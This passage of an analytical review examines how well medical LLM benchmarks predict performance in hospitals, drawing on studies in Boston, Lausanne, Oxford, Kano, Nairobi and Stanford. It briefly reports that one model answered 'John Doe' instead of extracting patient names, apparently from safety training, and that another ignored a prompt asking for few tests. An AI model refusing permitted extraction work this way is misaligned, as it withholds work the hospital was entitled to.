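Alaa and colleagues looked for the same relationship within each model. They tested whether a model that answers an exam question correctly is more likely to be right about a real patient whose care requires the same knowledge. They converted the correct answer to each MedQA question, either a drug or a diagnosis, into a standard code. They then searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten progress notes, written by doctors, that listed this drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan".

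Their main measure is

*α* = P(right on the real case | right on the matching MedQA question)

The vertical bar means "given", so *α* is a model's accuracy on real cases after discarding those that match questions it got wrong. From *α*, the MedQA score *m* and the accuracy *r* on all real cases, one can also work out the accuracy on the discarded cases:

*β* = (*r* − *mα*)/(1 − *m*)

GPT-4 got 71% of the MedQA questions right, so *β* is (0.28 − 0.71 × 0.29)/0.29, or about 0.26. The table compares GPT-4 with Llama 3. The last column is calculated here from the other three and assumes that every question had the same number of matching cases.

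| Model | MedQA (*m*) | All real cases (*r*) | After a right answer (*α*) | After a wrong answer (*β*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Llama 3's chance of being right about the patient rose from 39% to 56% when it answered the exam question correctly, while GPT-4's chance barely changed.

Alaa and colleagues write that *α* would approach 1 if MedQA had perfect criterion validity. But *α* depends on the difficulty of the real cases as well as on how well the exam predicts performance on them. If a model were right on half of the real cases after a correct exam answer and on none after an incorrect one, *α* would be only 0.5, even though the exam would be very informative. The difference between *α* and *β* is a better measure, and by that measure MedQA had some predictive value for Llama 3.

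GPT-4's figures are hard to interpret because it often gave no response to the real notes. If it had answered only half of them and the rest counted as errors, its accuracy on the cases it answered would have been 56%, about the same as Llama 3's *α*. The missing responses would still be a problem for a hospital, but a different prompt might fix them.

The matching was also crude. A question whose answer is metformin, a diabetes drug, could match the note of a patient who has taken metformin for years and is in hospital with a broken hip. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that two cases with the same answer may not be clinically similar. The real cases were harder in other ways too. They had no answer options, and their notes contained far more medical concepts than the exam vignettes.

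The paper's text ranks GPT-4 first on MedQA, but its results table puts PMY MedLlama ahead, with 0.75. This error does not affect the more important finding that Llama 3 did best on the real cases despite coming second to last of seven models on MedQA. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the two sets of scores as modest. The Spearman correlation calculated from their table is about −0.04 across the seven models, and leaving out GPT-4 raises it only to 0.12. With so few models, however, this result does not rule out a correlation of 0.59.

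### Abdominal pain in a Boston emergency department

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could diagnose patients from hospital records. They used the records of 2,400 people who came to a Boston hospital with abdominal pain and had appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis or cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder). In one version of the test, the model received all the relevant findings at once. In the other, it started with only the patient's history and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans before giving a diagnosis.

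The results are now dated. Privacy rules prevented the team from sending the records to commercial services, so it tested Llama 2 and four models derived from it. Llama 2 and two of the derived models had matched or beaten ChatGPT on medical exams. On 80 of the patients, with full information, the models were 16 to 25 percentage points less accurate than four hospital doctors. The team also ran three models on the harder version of the test with all the patients, and their accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points, with Llama 2 Chat dropping from 58.8% to 45.5%.

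The failures were often basic. When given a laboratory value with its normal range, Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of the low values as low. Changing the order of the findings changed its accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. Its accuracy on pancreatitis was also 21.6 points higher with only the history and laboratory results than with the full record. Exam questions are very unlikely to reveal this last weakness, because exam writers have already removed most of the irrelevant findings.

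Recent models do much better. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) reports results for both kinds of test on records from the same hospital database.

| Model | Full information | Gathering information itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, without reasoning | 90.4% | 83.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 82.0% | 51.3% |

Qwen 3.5 2B scored eight points below the larger Qwen model when given full information and 32 points below it when it had to gather the information itself. A hospital that chose the smaller model because it did nearly as well on complete cases would find it much further behind on incomplete ones. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the second test has 10,000 cases and 19 possible diagnoses. Judging by the margins of error, the first has about 2,400 cases, so it is probably Hager and colleagues' original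 set with four diseases. The longer list of diagnoses may account for some of the drop.

In 2024, Hager and colleagues found that Meditron, a medical version of Llama 2, described most cases of cholecystitis as "gallstones", without mentioning the inflammation. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) tested an agent called Decision2Care on the same four diseases, among others. It was more accurate than physicians for appendicitis, diverticulitis and pancreatitis, but less accurate for cholecystitis (77.7% against 80.0%). Of its wrong answers for cholecystitis, 68% were the code for gallstones without inflammation. The physicians read only 42 to 45 cases of each disease, so the margins of error on their scores are more than nine points. The repeated confusion is a better lead for a hospital than the comparison with physicians, because the hospital can easily check how its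 own model describes an inflamed gallbladder.

Hager and colleagues' study shows a gap between models' performance on exams and on a more realistic test, which is itself a benchmark. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* cites the study as evidence of a gap between evaluation and deployment, but no doctor or patient used the models in it.

### Predicting readmissions and refused claims

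Hospitals also want to predict which patients will return within a month or which claims an insurer will refuse. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests such predictions at NYU Langone, the health system behind the first of the two OpenEvidence studies. The benchmark uses 668,331 notes and has five tasks: predicting readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, refusal of an insurance claim, and the patient's burden of chronic illness. All the test notes are from 2024.

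Models with no training on these tasks predicted deaths well, with an AUROC of up to 94.2% (50% is no better than guessing). On the other four tasks, results ranged from 36.6% to 71.7%.

A low score like this could mean that the notes don't contain the answer. To check, the team trained a small model, Lang1-1B, on hospital notes and web text, then on labelled examples of each task. It beat the best untrained result on every task, by 1.7 points for deaths and 23.7 points for refused claims. The notes evidently contained useful information about refusals that the general models had not used. DeepSeek R1, which scored 92 on medical exams according to the BRIDGE team, did worst on refused claims.

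Jiang, Chen and colleagues also report that several models from the MedQA leaderboard did poorly. This result is less damning because the leaderboard models they name, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B and MedMobile, are all small. The comparison may also understate GPT-4o's performance. The hospital's version did not provide probabilities, so the team ran each question ten times and counted the answers, which allows only 11 risk levels, too few to rank thousands of patients finely. Newer general models may also have narrowed the gap.

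Repeated tests of Lang1 during its initial training are more convincing because they follow the same model over time, so differences between companies' models cannot explain the result. Lang1's accuracy on two public reading tests rose as it trained on more text, while its predictions on the hospital tasks stayed close to chance or below it. Those predictions improved only after training on labelled outcomes.

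A version of Lang1-1B trained on NYU readmissions was only 1.2 points worse at predicting readmissions in Boston than a version trained on Boston data. A test of the same task at another hospital may therefore be a better guide to local performance than a public exam, although this evidence comes from a single pair of hospitals in the northeastern United States.

Earlier work found a difference between medical knowledge and skill with clinical notes. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that PubMedGPT, a large model trained on research articles, was no better at tasks involving clinical notes than much smaller models trained on such notes.

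### Six small models in a Swiss hospital

*"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, a 2026 study from Lausanne University Hospital, examined whether the hospital could use any of the models that fit on its own computers. It tested six open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on seven tasks, mostly in French and using the hospital's own documents.

The simplest task resembles the public long-document tests. The team inserted two sentences into discharge letters of 1,000 to 3,000 words, one stating that the dinosaur is called Jackson and the other that Jackson is purple, and asked what colour the dinosaur was. Two other tasks were to find personal details, such as names and dates, and the side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for these three tasks, and the number of translated letters in which clinicians found invented content.

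| Model | Planted fact | Personal details | Side effects | Translations with invented content, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.8 | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 99.7 | 33 | 29 | 0 |
| Falcon3 10B | 97.7 | 34 | 23 | 1 |
| Phi4 14B | 92.8 | 34 | 35 | 2 |
| Meditron3 8B | 88.7 | 0 | 17 | 2 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 14B | 76.1 | 34 | 26 | 11 |

Llama 3.1 found the planted dinosaur almost every time but was second to last at finding side effects. Across the six models, the rank correlation between the two tasks is about −0.03, even though both used the same hospital's letters. A hospital that tested its models only with planted facts would have been falsely reassured about their ability to find side effects. Finding side effects is harder because the model has to decide, for example, whether the drug caused a patient's rash.

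The low scores for personal details need a different explanation, because these models can surely read a name. Five of the six scored zero for names, although Falcon3 scored 90 for dates. Meditron3 8B answered "John Doe" every time, and the Lausanne team suspects that safety training had taught it not to reveal names. The task was possible, since an older type of model that the hospital had trained on its own documents scored 94 overall. Worked examples helped on BRIDGE and might have helped here, but the team gave the language models none.

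Clinicians were dissatisfied with or neutral about the models' diagnoses and treatment plans for ten neurology patients. Ten cases are too few to establish an error rate, but the team argues that repeated serious errors in so small a sample are enough to reject a model. This is a reasonable basis for not deploying a model, although ten good answers would have been far too few to justify deployment.

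The local tests also had measurement problems. An automatic comparison of meaning ranked Phi4 first at translation, while clinicians preferred Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The team concludes that poor results on local data show why standard benchmarks are insufficient, but it tested the six models only on local tasks. To measure how well a public benchmark predicts local performance, it would have needed to run the same models on that benchmark and compare the rankings.

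### Why rankings carry over better than accuracy

A correlation describes whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. McKinney and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether the values agree, and they recommend reporting correlation, agreement and error separately. The distinction matters to a hospital that wants to know how many mistakes to expect.

A simple way to think about it is to split a model's score at a hospital into three parts:

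*y* = *g* + *c* + *f*

where *g* is the model's general ability, *c* depends on how easy the hospital's cases are, and *f* is how well this particular model suits this hospital's language, notes and output format. A public benchmark mostly measures *g*. The value of *c* is the same for every model, so it has no effect on their order.

In an invented example, three models score 80%, 70% and 60% on a public benchmark. At a hospital with short, typed letters, they score 75%, 66% and 54%. At a second hospital, where records are long and full of local abbreviations, they score 46%, 33% and 27%. The models rank in the same order at both hospitals as on the benchmark, so the rank correlation is 1, but the second hospital would greatly overestimate its best model's accuracy if it relied on the benchmark score of 80%.

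The third part, *f*, can change the order as well. It matters most when the models are similar. Suppose that *g* varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points and *f* with a standard deviation of 5. Even if the benchmark measured *g* perfectly, its correlation with the scores at the hospital would be

10/√(10² + 5²) ≈ 0.89

If the hospital shortlists only the best models, *g* might vary by only 2 points, and the correlation falls to 2/√(2² + 5²), or about 0.37. A benchmark can therefore be useful for ruling out weak models but a poor guide for choosing between the finalists. Studies that compare GPT-4 with tiny models, as many of those in Kim and Yoon's collection do, will overstate how useful a benchmark is to a hospital with a shortlist.

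Park and colleagues have some direct evidence on *f*. They had a second language model reword the records in their simulated hospital without changing the medical facts, then retested four models. On three of four tasks, the correlation between the models' rankings before and after the rewording was at least 0.80, so at most one pair of neighbours changed places. On the fourth task, retrieving records, the correlation was −0.40 because the models' scores were so close that small changes reordered them. Real hospitals differ in much more than wording, so the differences between them probably affect the rankings more.

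Even a correlation of 0.59 leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one model's score on a clinical task. If models' scores on the task have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 95% of them lie within 29 points of the average. If we treat 0.59 as an ordinary linear correlation, knowing a model's MedQA score narrows this range to √(1 − 0.59²), or 0.81, of its width, which is about 24 points either way. The hospital would also need to know the average score on its own task, which the benchmark cannot provide.

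By comparison, if a model gets 80 out of 100 randomly chosen local cases right, the 95% margin of error is about eight points. A hospital can therefore learn more about accuracy from a hundred local cases that clinicians have checked than from thousands of public exam questions. If it gives every shortlisted model the same cases, it can also use the paired test described earlier to compare them.

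### Which abilities carry over best

Benchmark scores have predicted clinical performance best on tasks that test medical knowledge. MedQA scores had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.80 with performance on questions about treatment, diagnosis and general clinical knowledge. These tasks are also the most like the exam, so a hospital can rely on this result mainly for tools that answer clinicians' factual questions. The result is weaker evidence of how well a model can diagnose a patient when it has to collect and sort the findings itself, as the results for Qwen 3.5 2B show.

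Medical exam scores are a poor guide to how well a model extracts information, and in Lausanne even scores on an easier search task in the same letters were no guide. One likely reason is that each hospital has its own rules about what to extract. If a hospital's oncologists count a mild rash as a side effect and the benchmark's annotators did not, a model can do well on one test and badly on the other even if it reads both sets of records equally well. A hospital with an extraction task should look for a public extraction benchmark with similar rules, and check it against local records before relying on it.

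There is little evidence on summarisation, even though many hospitals use models for it. Kim and Yoon have no separate category for it. The best summary score in Lausanne was 0.169 on an adjusted version of ROUGE, which counts shared words and so cannot show whether a summary left out an allergy. Nobody appears to have measured whether scores on a public test of omissions predict how often a model leaves information out of a hospital's own discharge summaries. The hypothetical hospital with its long records would need to know this.

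A bad result on an easy test may predict performance on other tasks better than a good one. Meditron3-Phi4 missed the planted fact in 39% of the letters that contained it, by far the most of the six models, and also produced by far the most translations with invented content. The Lausanne team traced its poor translations to further training that had cut its output short. The models that passed the easy test failed several others. This is one case among six models, but it is consistent with using benchmarks to look for weaknesses rather than to certify a model.

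No study seems to have appeared by December 2026 that ranks the same current models on a public suite and then on the same task at several hospitals, which would provide much better evidence. *MedGuideX* (2026) follows part of this design by testing models on MedQA, on 1,000 of the Boston abdominal cases and on diagnoses from an emergency department. Hospitals taking part in a larger study would first have to agree on scoring. For the emergency cases, one of the official measures could classify only about 30% of the diagnoses, so *MedGuideX* instead uses an LLM judge, which accepts a diagnosis with "clinically equivalent specificity". The hospitals would have to decide whether "gallstones" is close enough to an inflamed gallbladder.

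## Trials and monitoring of models in use

Even a test on a hospital's own records measures only the model's answers. The effect on patients also depends on what people ask the model and what they do with its replies. A trial can measure that effect by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Zhang, Jeong and colleagues want this kind of prospective evidence before deployment.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

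*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with members of the public. Andrew Bean, its lead author, also led the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, 1,298 people in Britain each received one of ten medical scenarios. Doctors wrote the scenarios. One, described in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), is about a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out with friends.

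The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use anything else, such as a search engine. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified the condition in 95% of cases and chose the right action in 56%. People using the same models identified the condition in 34% of cases and chose the right action in 44%. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that more than 40% of the control group named the condition, a significantly higher share than among the chatbot users.

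Small differences in wording could greatly change the model's advice. Two participants described symptoms of the same condition, bleeding around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model told them to seek immediate care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested that they had a migraine and should rest in a dark room.

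Using the models did not improve diagnosis, although their score of 95% suggested a large benefit. Their score of 56% for choosing the right action was a better guide, because it showed before anyone used them that they often chose the wrong one, as did the people who used them. However, the models date from 2024, and the participants were acting out a scenario. A person with a real headache knows more about it than a written description contains and has a stronger reason to ask again.

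### Where the 61 points went

The fall from 95% to 34% has several possible causes. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, try to measure them separately. They write the gap between benchmark and deployment as a sum:

deployment score − benchmark score = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + …

The analysis starts from the benchmark result and drops the benchmark's assumptions one at a time. Each Γ is the resulting change in the score.

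| Step | Right condition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full description, one message | 95% | – |
| Patients' own description, one message | 83% | −12 |
| Patients' own description, several messages | 64% | −19 |
| Participants' final answers in the trial | 34% | −30 |

Raman and colleagues use the term "task assumptions" for the assumptions about who writes the question and how many messages it takes. Anyone with a sample of real conversations can test these by comparing the sample with the benchmark's conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what happens after the model has replied, such as whether the user accepts its advice, and testing them requires data on what people do. Raman and colleagues attribute 31 of the 61 points to task assumptions and 30 to outcome assumptions, and conclude that a better benchmark could close only about half the gap.

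That conclusion depends on the order of the steps. They acknowledge that the order affects the individual figures but say that the total for the task assumptions stays the same. This is true only if both task assumptions come before the users' decisions. In the original order, users' decisions reduced the score from 64% to 34%, so about 53% of the right answers remained. If users' decisions came first and the same share remained, they would reduce the score from 95% to about 50%.

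| Order | Task assumptions | Outcome assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and messages first | 31 points | 30 points |
| Users' decisions first | 16 points | 45 points |

A better benchmark could therefore account for about a quarter to half of the gap. This estimate is rough because people may accept a larger share of diagnoses when the conversation is clearer.

The last 30 points are also a remainder that nobody measured directly, so they include every other difference between the conversations and the participants' final answers. Science News reports that participants sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis, which fits the label "user decisions". But the University of Oxford says that replies often mixed good and poor recommendations. If a model lists four conditions and the user picks the wrong one, the model's reply is partly responsible for the error. A benchmark could test for this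 by requiring one clear recommendation.

Raman and colleagues want benchmark developers to publish a *BenchmarkCard*, a form that sets out a test's assumptions. A hospital would then record on the card whether each assumption holds for its own use. Raman and colleagues fill in a card for the Oxford test as an example.

| Question on the card | Developer's answer | Does it hold in use? |
|---|---|---|
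| Who wrote the examples? | Experienced physicians | No, patients write their own questions |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Partly, as patients may leave things out |
| One message or several? | One | No |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, the user decides |
| What does the score measure? | How often the model is right | No, the result depends on what users do |

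The same card would look better for a tool that drafts discharge summaries. The hospital's software supplies the record in one message, so the only serious mismatch might be that a doctor edits the draft. However, the card doesn't show how much each mismatch matters, and Raman and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards improve decisions.

### Second opinions in Kano

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model with 21 community health workers and 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and could revise it after receiving the model's comments. A physician at the clinic independently examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

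The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of consultations that the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's comments reduced this share by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Slightly fewer plans lacked a necessary drug, but the number of useless tests rose.

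Laboratory results provided a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. The research team offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not a plan included them. The table shows how many tests each set of plans included and, in brackets, how many of the patients who tested positive had that test in their plan.

| Condition | Patients with a positive result | Original plans | Revised plans | Physicians' plans |
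|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 364 (13) | 334 (12) | 147 (9) |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 31 (2) | 46 (3) | 15 (3) |
| Anaemia | 49 | 48 (4) | 75 (5) | 22 (4) |

With the model's help, the health workers requested 27 more anaemia tests and found one more case. They also dropped 30 malaria tests, which was mostly an improvement because malaria was rare that season. One of the 30 would have been positive, but dropping it was the health worker's mistake, since the model's advice was to confirm the test result before treatment.

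The physicians would also have missed 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia, so they are an imperfect standard for judging the model's advice. GPT-5 was used to compare each of the model's recommendations with the physician's plan. The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient, of which 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plan closer. Choosing at random would have given 53%, so the health workers filtered out very little bad advice.

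Abaluck and colleagues also had academic doctors who had not met the patients review the notes of 59 of them, chosen because the clinic's physicians had rated the original plan as especially harmful or had seen a large change. The academic doctors found errors in 63% of the original plans and thought the model's comments reduced this by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the clinic's physicians saw a reduction of less than four points, which was not statistically significant.

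Most of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have been better at judging long-term risk, or the physicians may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the pills. Either way, the academic doctors were judging written cases, as physicians do when they write rubrics for a benchmark. A benchmark built from these notes would probably have shown a clear benefit.

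The prompt may have been part of the problem. It included an instruction to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition, yet the sample reply in the paper begins with advice to recheck and manage a patient's blood pressure. That advice was defensible, because the patient was about to receive a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. But the prompt also called for brief advice and few tests, and the model added dozens of tests. A general benchmark of instruction following might have been more relevant here than a medical exam.

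Raman and colleagues cite this study as an example of a gap between benchmark and deployment, with the health workers' favourable opinions as the benchmark. That stretches the word, because satisfaction is not a fixed test. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, by Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, is closer to a benchmark. It collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. On a sample of these questions, all five models tested received better ratings than local clinicians. Anyone relying on this result would have expected the model in Kano to improve the health workers' plans substantially. However, the Rwandan test covered the quality of answers to questions that health workers had thought to ask, whereas in Kano the model commented on finished plans.

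### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o, into its record system. The tool runs in the background while a clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an early study that Penda and OpenAI published in July 2025, compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the reductions were 19% and 22%. When staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the group with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically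 significant.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in medicine, to work with or without the tool. Treatment failure within 14 days, the main measure, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not.

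After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, even though the raw rate was slightly higher. This is probably because the share of patients who saw an officer with the tool differed greatly between clinics. It was 329 of 353 at one clinic and 90 of 675 at another. If the clinics with more AI-assisted officers also had sicker patients, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted result is still compatible with no effect, since the 95% interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

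The tool did improve the notes. Expert reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used it. The lack of a clear benefit for patients may be because only about 2% of them had a treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. The team estimates that detecting a modest effect on rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda also audits its clinics regularly, and a tool like this might help more where care is worse.

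GPT-4o scored 4.48 out of 5 on the Rwandan questions, well ahead of local clinicians. This suggested that it could improve the notes officers write, and in Nairobi it did. But no set of questions could have shown whether better notes would lead to fewer treatment failures.

### What Stanford records

A hospital still has to know how its system performs the year after a trial ends. Stanford Medicine has described in unusual detail how it monitors ChatEHR, which gives a language model access to a patient's record inside the hospital's own software. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,075 trained users opened more than 23,000 sessions in about three months after ChatEHR's general release in September 2025.

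ChatEHR has seven automations, which do fixed jobs such as finding patients who may need hospice care, and a chat window, where users can ask anything. For each automation, the team builds a test set from Stanford's own records, with answers that clinicians have agreed on. It repeats the test whenever the vendor updates or withdraws the model. It also periodically re-extracts some of the same patients' records to detect changes in the data that reach the model. Each test set works as a local benchmark, and clinicians' later corrections can become new items.

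Two pilot projects show why local tests are necessary even for tasks that use the same capability. In one, the model summarised patients' histories for an ear, nose and throat clinic, and two-thirds of the summaries were usable. In the other, it summarised nurses' shifts, and only one in eight summaries was useful. Both pilots were small, but a good summarisation score would have been a poor guide to performance on the second task. This is a problem for Kellogg and colleagues' proposal to monitor models by capability.

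The chat window is harder to monitor because nobody knows in advance what users will ask. The system logs response times, errors, cost and the types of record used, and a program sorts the questions by task. About 30% are requests for a summary. To check the summaries, the team samples 10% of conversations, splits each summary into individual claims and compares each claim with the record.

The 719 summaries in the sample averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each. Of these, 0.73 were hallucinations, which nothing in the record supported, and 1.60 were inaccuracies, which contradicted the record. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. In examples from an earlier pilot, staff mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers such as laboratory values, actions credited to the wrong person, and misunderstandings of the overall plan of care.

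The figures have no human comparison, so they don't show whether the model makes more errors than a doctor summarising the same records. They also don't show how many of the errors could harm a patient. Most importantly, the method does not detect omissions. The public tests of faithfulness don't either, so the benchmark and the monitoring could miss the same fault.

Early results from MedHELM, a public benchmark, helped the team choose which models to offer, and 10 of the 20 most common tasks in the chat window match tasks on MedHELM's list. But Shah and colleagues found benchmarks insufficient for monitoring the chat window, because no set of tests can cover every use.

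Vanderbilt University Medical Center has built a monitoring platform called VAMOS. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes how its designers began by asking future users what they needed. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* reports that the platform displays accuracy, fairness and drift, and that a group of health systems including Mass General Brigham is forming around an open-source version. A dashboard can display the accuracy of a model that writes summaries only if someone has first judged the summaries.

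### Edits, ratings and reviews

Edits are the easiest signal to collect, since the software can record whether a clinician changes or accepts the model's text. They are reliable only if clinicians notice mistakes. An earlier study of 16 Kenyan clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), suggests that they often don't. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). In 67 cases, the harmful advice appeared in the final note, so a hospital that treated acceptance as approval would have counted those cases as successes.

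An officer's rejection of a warning is equally ambiguous, because the warning may still have been right. In the Nairobi trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers fully followed only 19.5%. The experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified, so many of the rejected warnings were probably right.

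Ratings reflect only the users who choose to give them. About 5% of ChatEHR users give ratings, and two-thirds of those ratings are positive. For summaries of a patient's history, 73% were positive, although the average summary contained more than two unsupported claims. Users may not have noticed the errors, or may have found the summaries useful despite them. In Kano, health workers reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of consultations, yet 56% said when they left the study that it sometimes made errors. To report an error during a consultation, they had to fill in an explanation, which probably discouraged them.

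Having clinicians review sampled cases avoids these problems, but the results depend on the reviewers. Penda's quality team had audited 100 outputs of the first version of AI Consult and found none unsafe among the 99 it could assess. The physicians' review of the 16 clinics appears to cover the same version, since its dates fall between the releases of the first and second. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about one in 3,000, so the two teams must have used different standards or looked at different kinds of cases. A hospital should have two people review some of the cases, at least one of whom did not help build the system.

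Random samples are also inefficient for finding rare errors. Suppose that 1% of a hospital's model-written record summaries contain a serious omission, and clinicians review 50 random summaries a month. The chance that they find no omissions in a given month is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Now suppose that a public benchmark has shown that the model struggles with long inputs, and that 8% of the hospital's summaries of the longest tenth of records contain a serious omission. If the clinicians review 50 of those instead, the chance of finding none falls to 0.92⁵⁰, or less than 2%. Benchmark results can therefore make monitoring more efficient by helping clinicians choose which summaries to review. The hospital should still review some at random, because the errors may be concentrated elsewhere.

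In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It asks hospitals to find out, before deploying a tool, how the vendor tested it and whether those tests apply to their own setting. It also asks them to monitor tools after deployment, with closer attention to those that influence clinical decisions.

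### Comparing a benchmark with what happened in use

None of these studies used a public benchmark to find a weakness in a system and then confirmed it in the same system. The Oxford trial is similar in one respect, because the models' poor choice of actions showed up both when they were tested alone and when people used them. But its researchers wrote the scenarios for the trial, so it did not test whether a public benchmark predicts performance elsewhere.

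In Kenya, the opposite may have happened, with a review of real cases catching a weakness that a benchmark missed. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, physicians rated answers to 507 written cases. On a five-point scale where higher scores meant less potential harm, five models averaged between 4.29 and 4.68, and Kenyan clinicians averaged 3.16. A reader would not guess from these scores that harmful advice might appear in 7.8% of real records.

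The two findings are compatible, however. If 92% of a model's answers score 4.8 for safety and 8% score 1.5, the average is still about 4.5. Because an average can hide very low scores, a hospital that reads a safety benchmark should look for the share of answers that received them. The comparison is also indirect, because the benchmark included newer models and used written case descriptions, while AI Consult commented on notes typed by busy clinicians.

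Reviewers rated 4.2% of 1,000 automated red alerts in Nairobi as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. That is lower than the earlier figure of 7.8%, but it comes from a later version of the tool and covers only cases in which the model had raised a serious concern, so it doesn't show whether the model became safer.

Stanford could run a much better test with what it already has. For the ten common tasks that match MedHELM's list, it could compare several models' benchmark scores with their rates of unsupported claims in ChatEHR. It would have to give each model the same patients' records, since doctors may use different models for different kinds of patients. Clinicians would also have to check a sample of the responses for omissions.
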